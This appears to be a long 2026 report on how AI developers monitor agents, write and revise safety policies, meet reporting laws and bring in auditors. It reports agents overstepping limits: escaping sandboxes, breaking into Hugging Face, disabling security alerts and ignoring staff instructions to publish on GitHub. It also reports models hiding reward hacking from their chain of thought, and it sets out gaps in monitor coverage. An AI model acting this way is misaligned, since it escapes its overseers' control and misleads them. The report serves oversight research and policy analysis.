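OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after the monitoring system detects the activity. If the agent has probably violated a critical security boundary, the alert has the highest priority and the system pages the safety, security and research teams. These teams then have 30 minutes to confirm conclusively that the alert is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

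Under this rule, staff can stop an agent without proving that it has done something wrong, and they pause it if the case is unclear. Even within the time limits, an agent could carry on for an hour after the system first flagged it if each step took the full half-hour. The pause also depended on people responding to the page.

OpenAI has been automating that last step. Diario TI reports that in October it was working on a safeguard that would pause activity if nobody dismissed a critical alert within 30 minutes. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* adds that some critical alerts could already pause a workload automatically.

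In November the company announced a central off switch for its research systems. OpenAI's *Control Room* says the switch can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, explains how it works. Control Room gives every research job an identification number, and a job that uses agents must also have an approved safety case, a reasoned argument that it is safe enough to run. Each time the job needs output from a model, the software that runs the model checks whether the number is still valid. Cancelling the number therefore cuts the job off from the model, whatever the job's code does. If Control Room fails, the software refuses all requests.

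The 35 seconds start once a person or a monitor has decided to stop the job. Most of the delay in the August system came before that, while investigators and staff worked out what was happening.

### The October version

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a later, four-layer version of the system. The first layer consists of the activation classifiers. OpenAI is still studying whether they can detect unfamiliar kinds of misalignment, so it also passes on a random 5% of the traffic they did not flag. In the example above, a 5% sample would contain, on average, 0.5 of the ten bad actions that the detector missed. Sampling is therefore much better at revealing a common blind spot than at catching any particular case. Traffic from the most advanced RL runs and from staff use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, goes straight to the second layer.

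In the second layer, a model reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use, with the same context the agent had when it acted. If it flags suspicious behaviour, an investigating agent takes over as the third layer. The investigator can read the original agent's whole history, look up the purpose of a test, and run code in an isolated environment to check the evidence. On sensitive work, a fourth layer checks the original agent's account of its conduct against records kept outside the conversation, such as network logs.

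OpenAI runs separate investigators for security and alignment. The security investigator looks for incidents that someone may need to stop, such as an escape from a sandbox. The alignment investigator looks for behaviour worth studying even if it poses no immediate danger, and compares reports to find patterns. The alignment investigator is more likely to bring odd new tendencies to researchers' attention, since a system built only to stop security incidents would discard them as harmless.

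OpenAI tested its new monitors by replaying the recorded behaviour from the Hugging Face incident. In the replay, the monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first left their sandbox, and more than 30 hours before the agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI designed the monitors after the incident and ran the replay itself, so this was an easier test than an unfamiliar attack would be.

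A real incident in September is stronger evidence. During an OpenAI training run, a model found a way to reach the internet from an environment that was supposed to be isolated. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. OpenAI then paused RL on its frontier models while it strengthened the containment.

### How much the monitors cover

Before the summer of 2026, OpenAI mainly monitored internal deployments and RL runs of its frontier models, which it considered the riskiest work. It did not monitor every run in which a model could use tools. The August rules required monitoring of all RL training and evaluations involving tools for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For Astra, which might have critical cyber capabilities, OpenAI extended the requirement to all use with tools.

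OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computation used by the work being monitored, although the figure varies a lot between workloads. That is a considerable amount for a company short of computing power, and it would be far larger if the most powerful investigator had to read everything.

Because of false alarms, OpenAI does not page staff around the clock for every workload. Diario TI reports that only frontier training can trigger a page at any hour. OpenAI limits pages for most other traffic to working hours and switches them off for internal Codex use. It may therefore be some time before a person looks at a monitored action.

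In March, OpenAI said that it monitored 99.9% of its internal coding traffic. METR and Redwood Research, which reviewed the system as it stood on 21 July, reported in October that it had gaps. They estimated that only about 75% to 94% of traffic from internal agents running on GPT-5.5 or stronger models qualified for monitoring, according to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system*. The two figures describe different sets of traffic, so they do not directly contradict each other, but the second makes the first look less reassuring.

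OpenAI has since patched most of the weaknesses and widened coverage. By late October it was monitoring all internal Codex traffic, as well as every RL run, every evaluation and every environment with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, extends this to all internal deployments that use tools.

The outside evaluators METR and Redwood have not verified how well OpenAI's repairs work, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. METR's summary at first repeated OpenAI's statement that it had fixed everything, but METR corrected this a week later because one repair was still under way. METR (2026) also spent three weeks in March testing part of Anthropic's monitoring and security. It found several new vulnerabilities there too, though none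 severely undermined the main claims in Anthropic's risk report on Claude Opus 4.6.

### What the monitors have found

OpenAI published its first substantial results in March 2026, after five months of monitoring its internal coding agents. According to IT Brief UK, the monitoring system had reviewed tens of millions of coding sessions. About 1,000 conversations set off moderate alerts, many of them because staff were testing the monitor. None reached the highest severity level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious misalignment such as coherent scheming.

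The most common problem was that agents were too eager to finish the task. They sometimes worked around restrictions to do what a user had asked, especially if the request inadvertently encouraged it. OpenAI saw no evidence of motives beyond the task, such as self-preservation.

In one case OpenAI described, an automated loop kept asking an agent for the time. After hundreds of repetitions, the agent began replying with instructions of its own, including one to delete a folder of login keys. OpenAI thought this looked more like extreme confusion than a serious attack, while some readers of its account suspected that the model was trying to make the questions stop. Nobody would have written a test for this behaviour, and a monitor designed to detect only break-ins might have missed it.

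The monitor flagged every incident that employees had separately reported, and others that they had not. This is a useful minimum check, but employees report only what they notice, so it provides little evidence about misbehaviour that is hard for both people and models to see. The monitor raised no alerts at the highest level, but that also provides little evidence about such misbehaviour.

The monitor was one of OpenAI's newest models, GPT-5.4 Thinking. Critics asked whether a model that had begun to scheme would report a copy of itself. OpenAI's researchers accepted that collusion was a concern, and said several monitors, including older models, reviewed each session. They still preferred to rely mainly on the strongest monitor, because most of the misalignment they saw was an obsession with completing the task. Later tests gave this preference some support. Monitors based on GPT-5.6 Sol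 caught significantly more cases than those based on its sibling models, Terra and Luna. Part of the difference arose because OpenAI had optimised the monitoring prompt for Sol.

OpenAI has disclosed another case, in which an agent disabled security alerts. A user had told the agent not to send messages on Slack, the workplace chat service, and it took this to include notifications from the monitoring system. OpenAI presents the case as a lesson in how models interpret instructions. An agent can weaken its own supervision without trying to escape it, so a developer cannot judge how serious an incident is from the agent's motive alone.

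OpenAI also counts misalignment flags during RL. A rise between training steps can show that training is reinforcing a new behaviour, and the company uses the counts when it decides whether to continue, change or pause a run. The counts are harder to compare between models, because the users and tasks differ. A safeguard that blocks an action also prevents researchers from learning what the model would have done next.

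### How training can spoil the chain of thought

Most of these findings depend partly on models writing down what they are doing. Penalising a model in training whenever its chain of thought reveals bad intentions can teach it to leave those intentions out.

Suppose that a programming task gives 1 point if the code passes the tests. An honest attempt passes 20% of the time, and cheating always passes. The developer deducts 1 point if the chain of thought mentions cheating. An honest attempt then earns 0.2 points on average and an admitted cheat earns nothing, so the penalty appears to work. But a cheat that the model doesn't mention still earns the full point. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour scores best, which here is cheating without mentioning it. OpenAI has seen this in experiments where agents continued to exploit the reward but kept any mention of it out of their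 chain of thought.

For this reason, OpenAI leaves the reward unchanged when a monitor flags a training sample, and keeps the sample in training. The drawback is that a detected cheat still counts as a success, so the developer has to deal with it in other ways, such as fixing the environment or having the grader penalise the action itself. OpenAI recommended both in guidelines on RL published on 29 September, described in The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. OpenAI also recommended that automated graders should not have access to the model's reasoning, and that developers should store records of agents' activity where nobody can alter them.

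Both companies have broken their own rules on this by accident. A technical error exposed the chain of thought to scoring programs in about 8% of Mythos Preview's RL episodes. The affected tasks were operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and a small set of scientific and technical problems. Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 had been trained with the same error. Anthropic does not know how much it affected Mythos Preview's reasoning, but thinks it may have made the model somewhat better at keeping secrets or at reasoning without writing its thoughts down.

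In *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL*, OpenAI disclosed that it had graded chains of thought in some training runs for several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. A new automated system discovered the mistake. OpenAI found no clear reduction in how much the chains of thought revealed about the models' reasoning, but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. It still expects that enough training of this kind would make chains of thought unreliable for monitoring.

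Grading the chain of thought may also affect later models indirectly, even after the developer stops doing it. Early in training, Mythos Preview learned from transcripts of older Claude models, which had learned from still older ones. Some of the models at the start of that line had an incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning.

Even without such training, a chain of thought may leave out important information. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) cites research, some of it by Anthropic, showing that chains of thought do not always accurately reflect a model's motives. Pachocki told reporters that OpenAI knew of the risk and had designed its training to reduce it. But the company now says advanced models, including Astra, have gained more control over what their chains of thought reveal.

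Anthropic has little confidence that any frontier model gives a complete account of its reasoning. But it argues that a model that needs to write out its steps to solve a hard problem should struggle to work through an equally complicated plan without leaving some trace in the text. To check that the text meant what it appeared to mean, Anthropic replaced Mythos Preview's reasoning on mathematics problems with a paraphrase. The model did just as well, so it was not relying on a code hidden in the wording.

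This argument applies best to long, complicated schemes. It applies less well to harmful acts that take little thought, such as subtly underperforming on a task, and it will weaken as models learn to do more without writing anything down.

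## The written rules: what is tracked, what a finding triggers and who decides

The leading developers have written policies for deciding whether to delay a release, stop a training run or carry on when a test, audit or monitor reveals something worrying. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, these policies share many features, such as a timetable for tests, conditions for halting development and some form of oversight. But each company writes its own policy, judges its own models by it and can rewrite it. Laws in California and the European Union now add some duties that the companies cannot change.

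### What OpenAI tracks

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dates from April 2025. It deals only with severe harm, which for OpenAI means killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or causing economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI gives a capability its closest attention, as a "tracked category", if the risk meets five criteria:

1. Plausible: OpenAI can identify a path from the capability to severe harm.
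2. Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely follow the potential for that harm.
3. Severe: the harm would be on the scale described above.
4. Net new: nobody could have caused the same harm, at the same scale and cost, with the tools of 2021.
5. Instantaneous or irremediable: people would feel the harm at once, or would have no feasible way to stop it once it began.

These criteria keep the list short, but they also tend to exclude unexpected abilities, because developers can't trace a path to harm from an ability they haven't imagined or have a test ready for it.

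Three categories currently meet all five criteria, and each has two thresholds.

| Category | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Helps a novice to create a known biological or chemical threat | Helps an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes one without human help when connected to equipment |
| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of software flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems, or carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
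| AI self-improvement | Helps each OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career research engineer would have in 2024 | Outperforms human research scientists, or produces a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

A model at the High level makes an existing route to severe harm much more dangerous, so OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model at the Critical level could open an unprecedented route to severe harm, so OpenAI also needs safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release.

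OpenAI also has five research categories, for abilities that do not meet the criteria for tracking but might contribute to severe harm: acting alone over long periods, sandbagging, self-replication, undermining safeguards, and helping with nuclear or radiological weapons. It promises to study these and develop better tests for them. All three tracked categories concern capability, and propensity appears only in the research categories. OpenAI's planned response to a model that tends to undermine its safeguards, for instance, applies only if the model has reached High or Critical in a tracked category.

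Persuasion, which OpenAI tracked in 2023, is now in neither group. OpenAI decided that it did not meet the criteria and handles it through usage rules and investigations of misuse.

### From a test result to a decision

Before releasing a model, OpenAI runs automated tests with preset pass marks. Staff compile the results in a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders. The group can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold, or ask for a "deep dive" with expert red-teaming, laboratory studies or outside evaluators. It also considers how reliable the tests are, so its decision need not follow from the scores alone.

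If the model has crossed a threshold, staff write a second document, the Safeguards Report. It lists the ways the release could lead to severe harm, the safeguards against each, the evidence that they work, and the risk that remains. The group then recommends releasing the model, testing the safeguards further or strengthening them. The chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review it, and the board can reverse it.

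OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group only advises. The company's leadership appoints the group's chair and members to one-year terms and can make decisions without it. OpenAI specifies that the group cannot "filibuster". Leadership can therefore decide quickly in an emergency, for which there is also a fast-track procedure, but only the board can overrule a chief executive who wants to go ahead.

The rules also leave the standard of proof open. OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, but doesn't say how small the risk must be or how sure the company must be that it is that small. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, the critic ailabwatch welcomed the 2025 version's greater attention to misaligned models inside the company, but concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because it leaves this standard open.

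### The promised revision

In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it would revise the framework because it needed a broader approach to the models it expected to build. The framework applies if a new deployment has a plausible chance of reaching a threshold, so someone first has to forecast how capable the model is. The attack on Hugging Face had exposed the weakness of relying on such forecasts. Pachocki said OpenAI was not monitoring the model because it had underestimated what the model could do, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

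A month later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to document the safety of any frontier RL run before continuing it. OpenAI was still working on a framework to make this a rule. The company does not appear to have published the revision by early December, so the April 2025 version remains the latest.

The delay matters because OpenAI wrote in that version that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced on 1 September 2026 that Astra had reached that level. For a Critical model, the 2025 rules commit OpenAI only to halting further development until it has specified good enough safeguards. OpenAI has since described its new safeguards in a series of posts, which outsiders have to piece together to learn what it now requires of itself.

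### Anthropic's thresholds and Risk Reports

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July has four thresholds, two of which concern chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it significantly helps people with basic technical training to make known weapons, and the higher one if it can replace the scarce experts needed to develop new ones. A third threshold covers AI systems that a company relies on heavily and that have enough access and skill to commit sabotage that later leads to catastrophe. Anthropic has no separate threshold for cyberattacks, which OpenAI and Google DeepMind both track.

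The fourth threshold concerns automated research. A model reaches it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automation has plausibly doubled the pace of AI progress. METR's November estimate that Anthropic's capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before is close to the threshold. But METR's baseline may differ from the policy's, which is the fastest sustained progress Anthropic has seen without much help from AI. Anthropic itself decides whether a model has reached the threshold.

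Crossing a threshold does not automatically trigger a pause. Until February 2026 Anthropic had promised to pause if it could not make its models safe enough. It then dropped this promise but kept all its existing protections, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI. Anthropic now separates the measures it will take by itself from those it thinks the whole industry should take, and commits only to the first. It argues that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful ones will set the pace.

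GovAI's initial reaction was "rather negative". Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* is more critical, arguing that Anthropic broke promises people had relied on when making important decisions. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it could still pause whenever it thought fit. This commits the company to nothing, and it would have had that freedom anyway. The one promise that remains is to delay development if Anthropic has a model that crosses the research threshold and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The delay would last until Anthropic can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk, or until it loses its lead.

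Anthropic has replaced the old promise with a Risk Report, which it publishes every three to six months. The report must estimate the remaining risk and explain why the benefits justify it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the report and decide what to do. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to hold the company to its public mission. Anthropic also shares the full report with at least 200 employees, who could object if the public version were misleading.

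### Google DeepMind's early alarms

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets "critical capability levels" for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and AI research. In April the company added lower "tracked" levels for some, so that it starts to act when a risk is significant but not yet severe. frontierrisk notes in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* that the update also raised the security standard for models open to misuse, with new measures against insiders and well-funded criminals.

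Google DeepMind also sets alert thresholds, meant to warn staff that a model might reach a critical level before its next full assessment. When a model sets off an alert, staff estimate how close it is to that level and write a response plan, which usually adds safeguards. If the model is still far from the critical level and the risk is acceptable, the plan may instead adjust the alert threshold. That makes sense if the test turned out to be too easy, but it also lets the company change the threshold after a model has crossed it.

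Google's rules are weaker for models it uses only internally. For models open to misuse, Google requires deployment safeguards only before external release. For models that could automate AI research, it also requires them before high-risk internal use, but not before further development. Security measures to protect the model's parameters apply throughout.

All three companies take their competitors into account. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) allows OpenAI to relax its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, but OpenAI must first confirm that the situation has changed, announce the adjustment publicly and stay more protective than the rival. At Anthropic, the board and the Trust must approve a Risk Report that relies heavily on such an argument. Google DeepMind counts other companies' models among the factors in deciding whether the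 remaining risk is acceptable. This reasoning is sound for a single release, since a model adds little danger if an equally capable one is already available. But if every company reasons this way, the weakest safeguards in the industry can lower the standard for everyone else.

### When a surprise fits no category

These policies do not cover findings such as GPT-4o's sycophancy in April 2025. Nobody expected it to kill thousands of people, and OpenAI had removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework earlier that month. The company withdrew the update, though no threshold required it. It later promised to let behavioural problems block a launch, but that promise was separate from the framework.

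A surprising finding that could involve severe harm would be more likely to reach the right people. OpenAI can put an urgent finding on its fast track and add a tracked category when it learns something significant. Its rules also cover minor updates that turn out to be unexpectedly capable. But the framework sets no required response to findings outside the tracked categories.

Anthropic's third threshold can include many unexpected tendencies because it concerns what a model might do with its access rather than a particular skill. The company must publish an analysis within 30 days if it finds that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of this kind, or of automating research, than any it has already analysed publicly. Other kinds of danger would have no such deadline, but the next Risk Report could include them because the policy's list of threats is a minimum. The Responsible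 Scaling Officer decides how to interpret unclear cases.

Google DeepMind's approach is better suited to unexpected abilities. After each round of later training, it compares the model's general performance with that of the last version it fully assessed. A large improvement can prompt a closer look even if nobody knows which dangerous skill might have improved, but that look consists mainly of tests for the four listed domains. The company says it is still looking for new domains but gives no timetable for adding one.

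All three policies therefore take some account of surprises, but they leave the response to unlisted ones largely to judgement. This is hard to avoid, because a rule that halted work after every odd result would halt it constantly. As a result, the outcome depends heavily on who is judging and what they stand to lose.

### The possible responses

The mildest response is to test more. When OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical, it expanded its testing of the safeguards and security controls. OpenAI can also strengthen its security. After the Hugging Face attack, it started redesigning its research systems so that an intruder or a model that took over one task would have to break through something else to reach the internet.

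A company can also restrict access by checking users' identities, releasing a model to small groups first, or reserving its most dangerous abilities for people with a good reason to use them. Anthropic, for example, exempts some trusted users from the filters that block help with biological weapons. These measures reduce misuse by strangers but do much less about a model that misbehaves no matter who is using it.

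Pausing work is a more disruptive response. Immediately after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI stopped using frontier models for research tasks that let them run code or reach the internet, then decided task by task which could resume. It also paused RL for two weeks on the models it was preparing for release, and in August its largest planned RL run was still on hold. The Chinese technology site ITHome (2026) reports that OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for another 11 days after a model got around its network restrictions in September.

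A pause gives staff time to find the cause of a fault, retrain the model or repair the systems around it before the model can do more harm, but it doesn't fix the fault by itself. Disclosure doesn't either, but it lets other developers look for the same fault and outsiders judge whether the response was adequate.

Companies can also act without a finding. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment. As an experiment, it would also wait 14 days before using any new frontier model for AI capabilities research. Anthropic said it had decided on the training delay independently of any security incident, according to the Greek technology site InfoCom (2026), which cites TechCrunch.

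The 14-day wait gives auditors and monitors some time to notice faults in a model before Anthropic uses it for research. During that research, a model with an undetected fault could pass the fault on to its successor or sabotage the successor's tests. Mythos Preview's reckless behaviour first became clear in internal use, so a delay at this point seems well placed, though a rare fault could easily take longer than two weeks to appear.

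The effect on the overall pace of AI is probably small. In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026), forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. Smaller-scale research continues during the delay. Neither step follows from a threshold in Anthropic's policy, so the company's leaders could end either one without breaking the policy.

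### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act places duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models. They can show they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. The code's chapter on safety and security comes closest to requiring a search for emergent behaviour. It commits developers to include open-ended testing in their evaluations to find unexpected behaviour, the limits of a model's abilities and emergent properties. It names four serious risks (weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control) and commits developers to look for others. But it does not specify how much open-ended testing is enough.

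California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, and to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, imposes similar duties from January 2027. All three sets of rules have deadlines for reporting incidents.

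| Rules | What the developer must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU code | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU code | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| EU code | A death | 10 days |
| EU code | Serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days |
| SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
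| RAISE Act | Safety incident | 72 hours |

Under SB 53, a critical safety incident can be a model's behaviour as well as an accident. The definition includes a model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring, provided the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it. A developer can therefore keep most of what its auditors find private, but might have to report the same behaviour to the state if it occurred in real internal use.

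OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets the EU and Californian rules. It considers harm from a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage, a threshold far below the one in the Preparedness Framework. It also covers manipulation and loss of control, but OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation and most of its levels for loss of control exploratory. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that, under the EU rules, OpenAI must consider at least every six months whether to update its reports on its most capable models.

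Warnings can come from monitors, employees, users, regulators or the press. OpenAI's staff then decide whether an event is a safety incident, how serious it is and whether the law requires a report. The authorities may have no way of knowing about an event that the company classifies as minor.

### Auditors and assessors

In September 2026 leading US companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that includes independent assessment of their safety controls. According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to hire outside auditors and form internal safety teams by the end of the year. Minimum standards for companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the first auditors may start work without agreed standards to check against.

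ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes the tasks of four outside organisations that OpenAI has already brought in. Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, will examine whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against the company and whether its safeguards would detect this. METR will assess alignment and monitoring on OpenAI's largest RL run, and Goodfire will analyse models during training. Transluce, a research group that builds tools for understanding AI systems, will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests, which is the most direct check on whether the company is testing for the right problems.

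The terms of Apollo's work show how independent such an assessor can be. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes terms under which a team of six will spend four months at OpenAI and publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it can't ask Apollo to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

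Altman had promised more in September, when he said evaluators would have "employee-like access". In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the safety research group Nightingale objects that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. Von Arx says talking to staff helps evaluators find their blind spots. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such assessments, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to people it has not approved in advance.

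Anthropic promises a full outside review of a Risk Report only if the report covers a model that has crossed the automated research threshold and its public version omits important information. The Trust can also request a review at any time. The policy bars organisations with a financial interest in Anthropic from acting as reviewers, and says reviewers should not depend entirely on AI companies for their income and reputation. Once a year, an outside party checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but not whether its conclusions were right.

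### Companies as judges of their own models

The main criticism of this arrangement is that the people who decide whether a model is too dangerous work for a company that earns money by releasing it. They also choose the thresholds, the tests and the standard of proof, and decide how much of the result to publish. Even an honest team has a reason to prefer the more convenient reading of an ambiguous result when it is under pressure to launch, and audit results are often ambiguous.

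California made a version of this argument in court in November 2026. ITPro reports that the state sued OpenAI, and that California's attorney general accused the company of a culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety. The attorney general described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. Judging by that number, a government may learn much more by investigating a company than by relying on what it publishes, though the lawsuit gives only one side's case.

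Axios reported that month, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026), that many staff at the two companies doubted whether their most powerful internal models, which had been difficult to contain or control in tests, could be released safely. Some insiders expected to solve the problem, while others wanted training to stop. Staff at both companies were also discussing whether to keep future frontier models for internal use.

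OpenAI replied that its new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold models back, but that keeping a model internal does not by itself make it safe. The attack on Hugging Face by a model that OpenAI used only in research supports Anthropic's point. The written rules are also often weakest for internal models, which outsiders see least.

AI developers sometimes act on findings or publish them even when doing so is against their immediate interests. OpenAI placed Astra in its highest risk level and held up expensive training runs, and Anthropic has published unflattering findings about its own models. But OpenAI made its largest changes after an attack on another company, and outsiders cannot tell how often companies have privately decided that a finding did not matter.

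The companies say that voluntary rules are not enough, largely because of competition. OpenAI says it had to decide to pause training without knowing whether other developers applied comparable standards, InfoCom reports. The company argues that shared standards would keep developers that take more precautions from falling behind.

OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, published in October, asks governments to strengthen public bodies that can test models before release and to support independent assessments.

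In late November Altman and Brockman also proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. To pass a limit, a company would have to show its safeguards were adequate. For the first limit, the main requirement would be that people can still monitor what the model is doing. According to InfoCom, the proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits and what role governments would have.

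## Four surprises in 2026 and what the developers did

Between April and September 2026, Anthropic had to decide how to respond to surprising model behaviour once, and OpenAI three times. The first and last cases concerned the ability to attack computer systems. In the other two, models went beyond what anyone had asked them to do. OpenAI learned of one of these only after its models had broken into another company.

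### Claude Mythos Preview: hacking ability without hacking training

In March 2026 Anthropic wrote that Claude Opus 4.6 was much better at finding and repairing software flaws than at exploiting them. A month later, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reported in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* that this was not true of the company's next model, Mythos Preview. Given a set of flaws in the Firefox browser, Opus 4.6 had produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181 and partly succeeded in 29 more cases.

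Anthropic also regularly tests its models on about 1,000 open-source projects and grades the worst failure they can cause, from 1 for a basic crash to 5 for complete control of the program. Opus 4.6 got past level 2 only once from roughly 7,000 starting points. Mythos Preview reached level 5 on ten projects, all fully patched.

Carlini and colleagues say that Anthropic did not explicitly train the model to do this. They attribute the ability to general improvements in programming, reasoning and working independently, which also made the model better at repairing flaws. If they are right, a developer can't easily keep the useful skill without the dangerous one.

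Mythos Preview scored close to the maximum on most of Anthropic's existing security benchmarks, so the researchers tested it on real software. If it found a flaw that nobody knew about, it could not simply have remembered it. They put a program on an isolated machine, asked the model in a short paragraph to find a security flaw, and let it experiment. Many copies worked in parallel on different files, and another copy then checked whether each reported flaw was real and important.

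One of the flaws was a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The whole search of OpenBSD took about 1,000 runs and cost less than $20,000. Within weeks the researchers had found thousands of flaws that the model rated high or critical in severity. Outside experts checked 198 of the reports and gave exactly the same rating as the model in 89% of them. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model to find a way into a program overnight, and had a working exploit the next morning.

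Software maintainers had fully repaired fewer than 1% of the flaws when Anthropic announced the model on 7 April, so the company could not publish most of its evidence. It published digital fingerprints of some unreleased findings instead, which will let it prove later that it had them at the time.

Anthropic gave only a limited group of companies and open-source developers access to Mythos Preview, through a programme called Project Glasswing. The group was responsible for important software, and Anthropic wanted them to repair their systems before models of similar ability became widely available. Carlini and colleagues expect such models to help defenders more than attackers in the long run, but think attackers could have the advantage at first if developers release them carelessly.

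### Was the hacking ability overstated?

Sceptics accused Anthropic of exaggerating. Some pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well on a range of security benchmarks, and that its launch had not led to a catastrophe. In June, Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and reached one conclusion about exploiting flaws and another about finding them.

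To compare models on exploits, Epoch combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% range 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). The two models had looked closer than this partly because some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview that was about as good as GPT-5.5, while Glasswing's members received a stronger version. Several of the benchmarks were also too easy to separate the two models.

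The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. The number of serious flaws on public record across 21 notable organisations was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above in May. But Glasswing came with up to $100 million in free use of the model, so the increase could simply reflect more searching. AISLE, a security start-up, claimed that some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, though recognising a known flaw is probably easier than finding a new one.

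Users also disagreed about how good the model was at finding flaws. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, considered it as good as elite security researchers, although the model found no new kinds of flaw. In curl, a heavily checked code library that several AI tools had already examined, the model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than the earlier tools. Epoch AI concluded that older models were already good at finding flaws, and that the new model's advantage at this task was mostly that it raised fewer false alarms and was better at judging which flaws mattered.

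Epoch's review suggests that Anthropic was right about exploits but may have overstated the improvement in finding flaws. It also qualifies how emergent the ability was, since anyone who extended the existing trend would have expected a model this good at exploits about seven months later. The surprise was largely in the timing, which still mattered because defenders had that much less time to prepare. GPT-5.5 was on the market by the time of the review, so Glasswing's members probably had a head start of months at most.

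### The long-running model that would not stop

In May 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. The company had designed the model to work alone for very long periods, and a limited number of staff were using it under monitoring. Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they reached the limits of their sandbox. OpenAI reported on 20 July that this one often kept going and sometimes looked for ways to act outside the sandbox.

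In one case, staff had the model work on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It found a real improvement. Staff had told it to post its results only on the company's Slack, but the contest's instructions were to post them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model followed the contest's instructions, spending an hour finding a way out of its sandbox and then publishing its entry.

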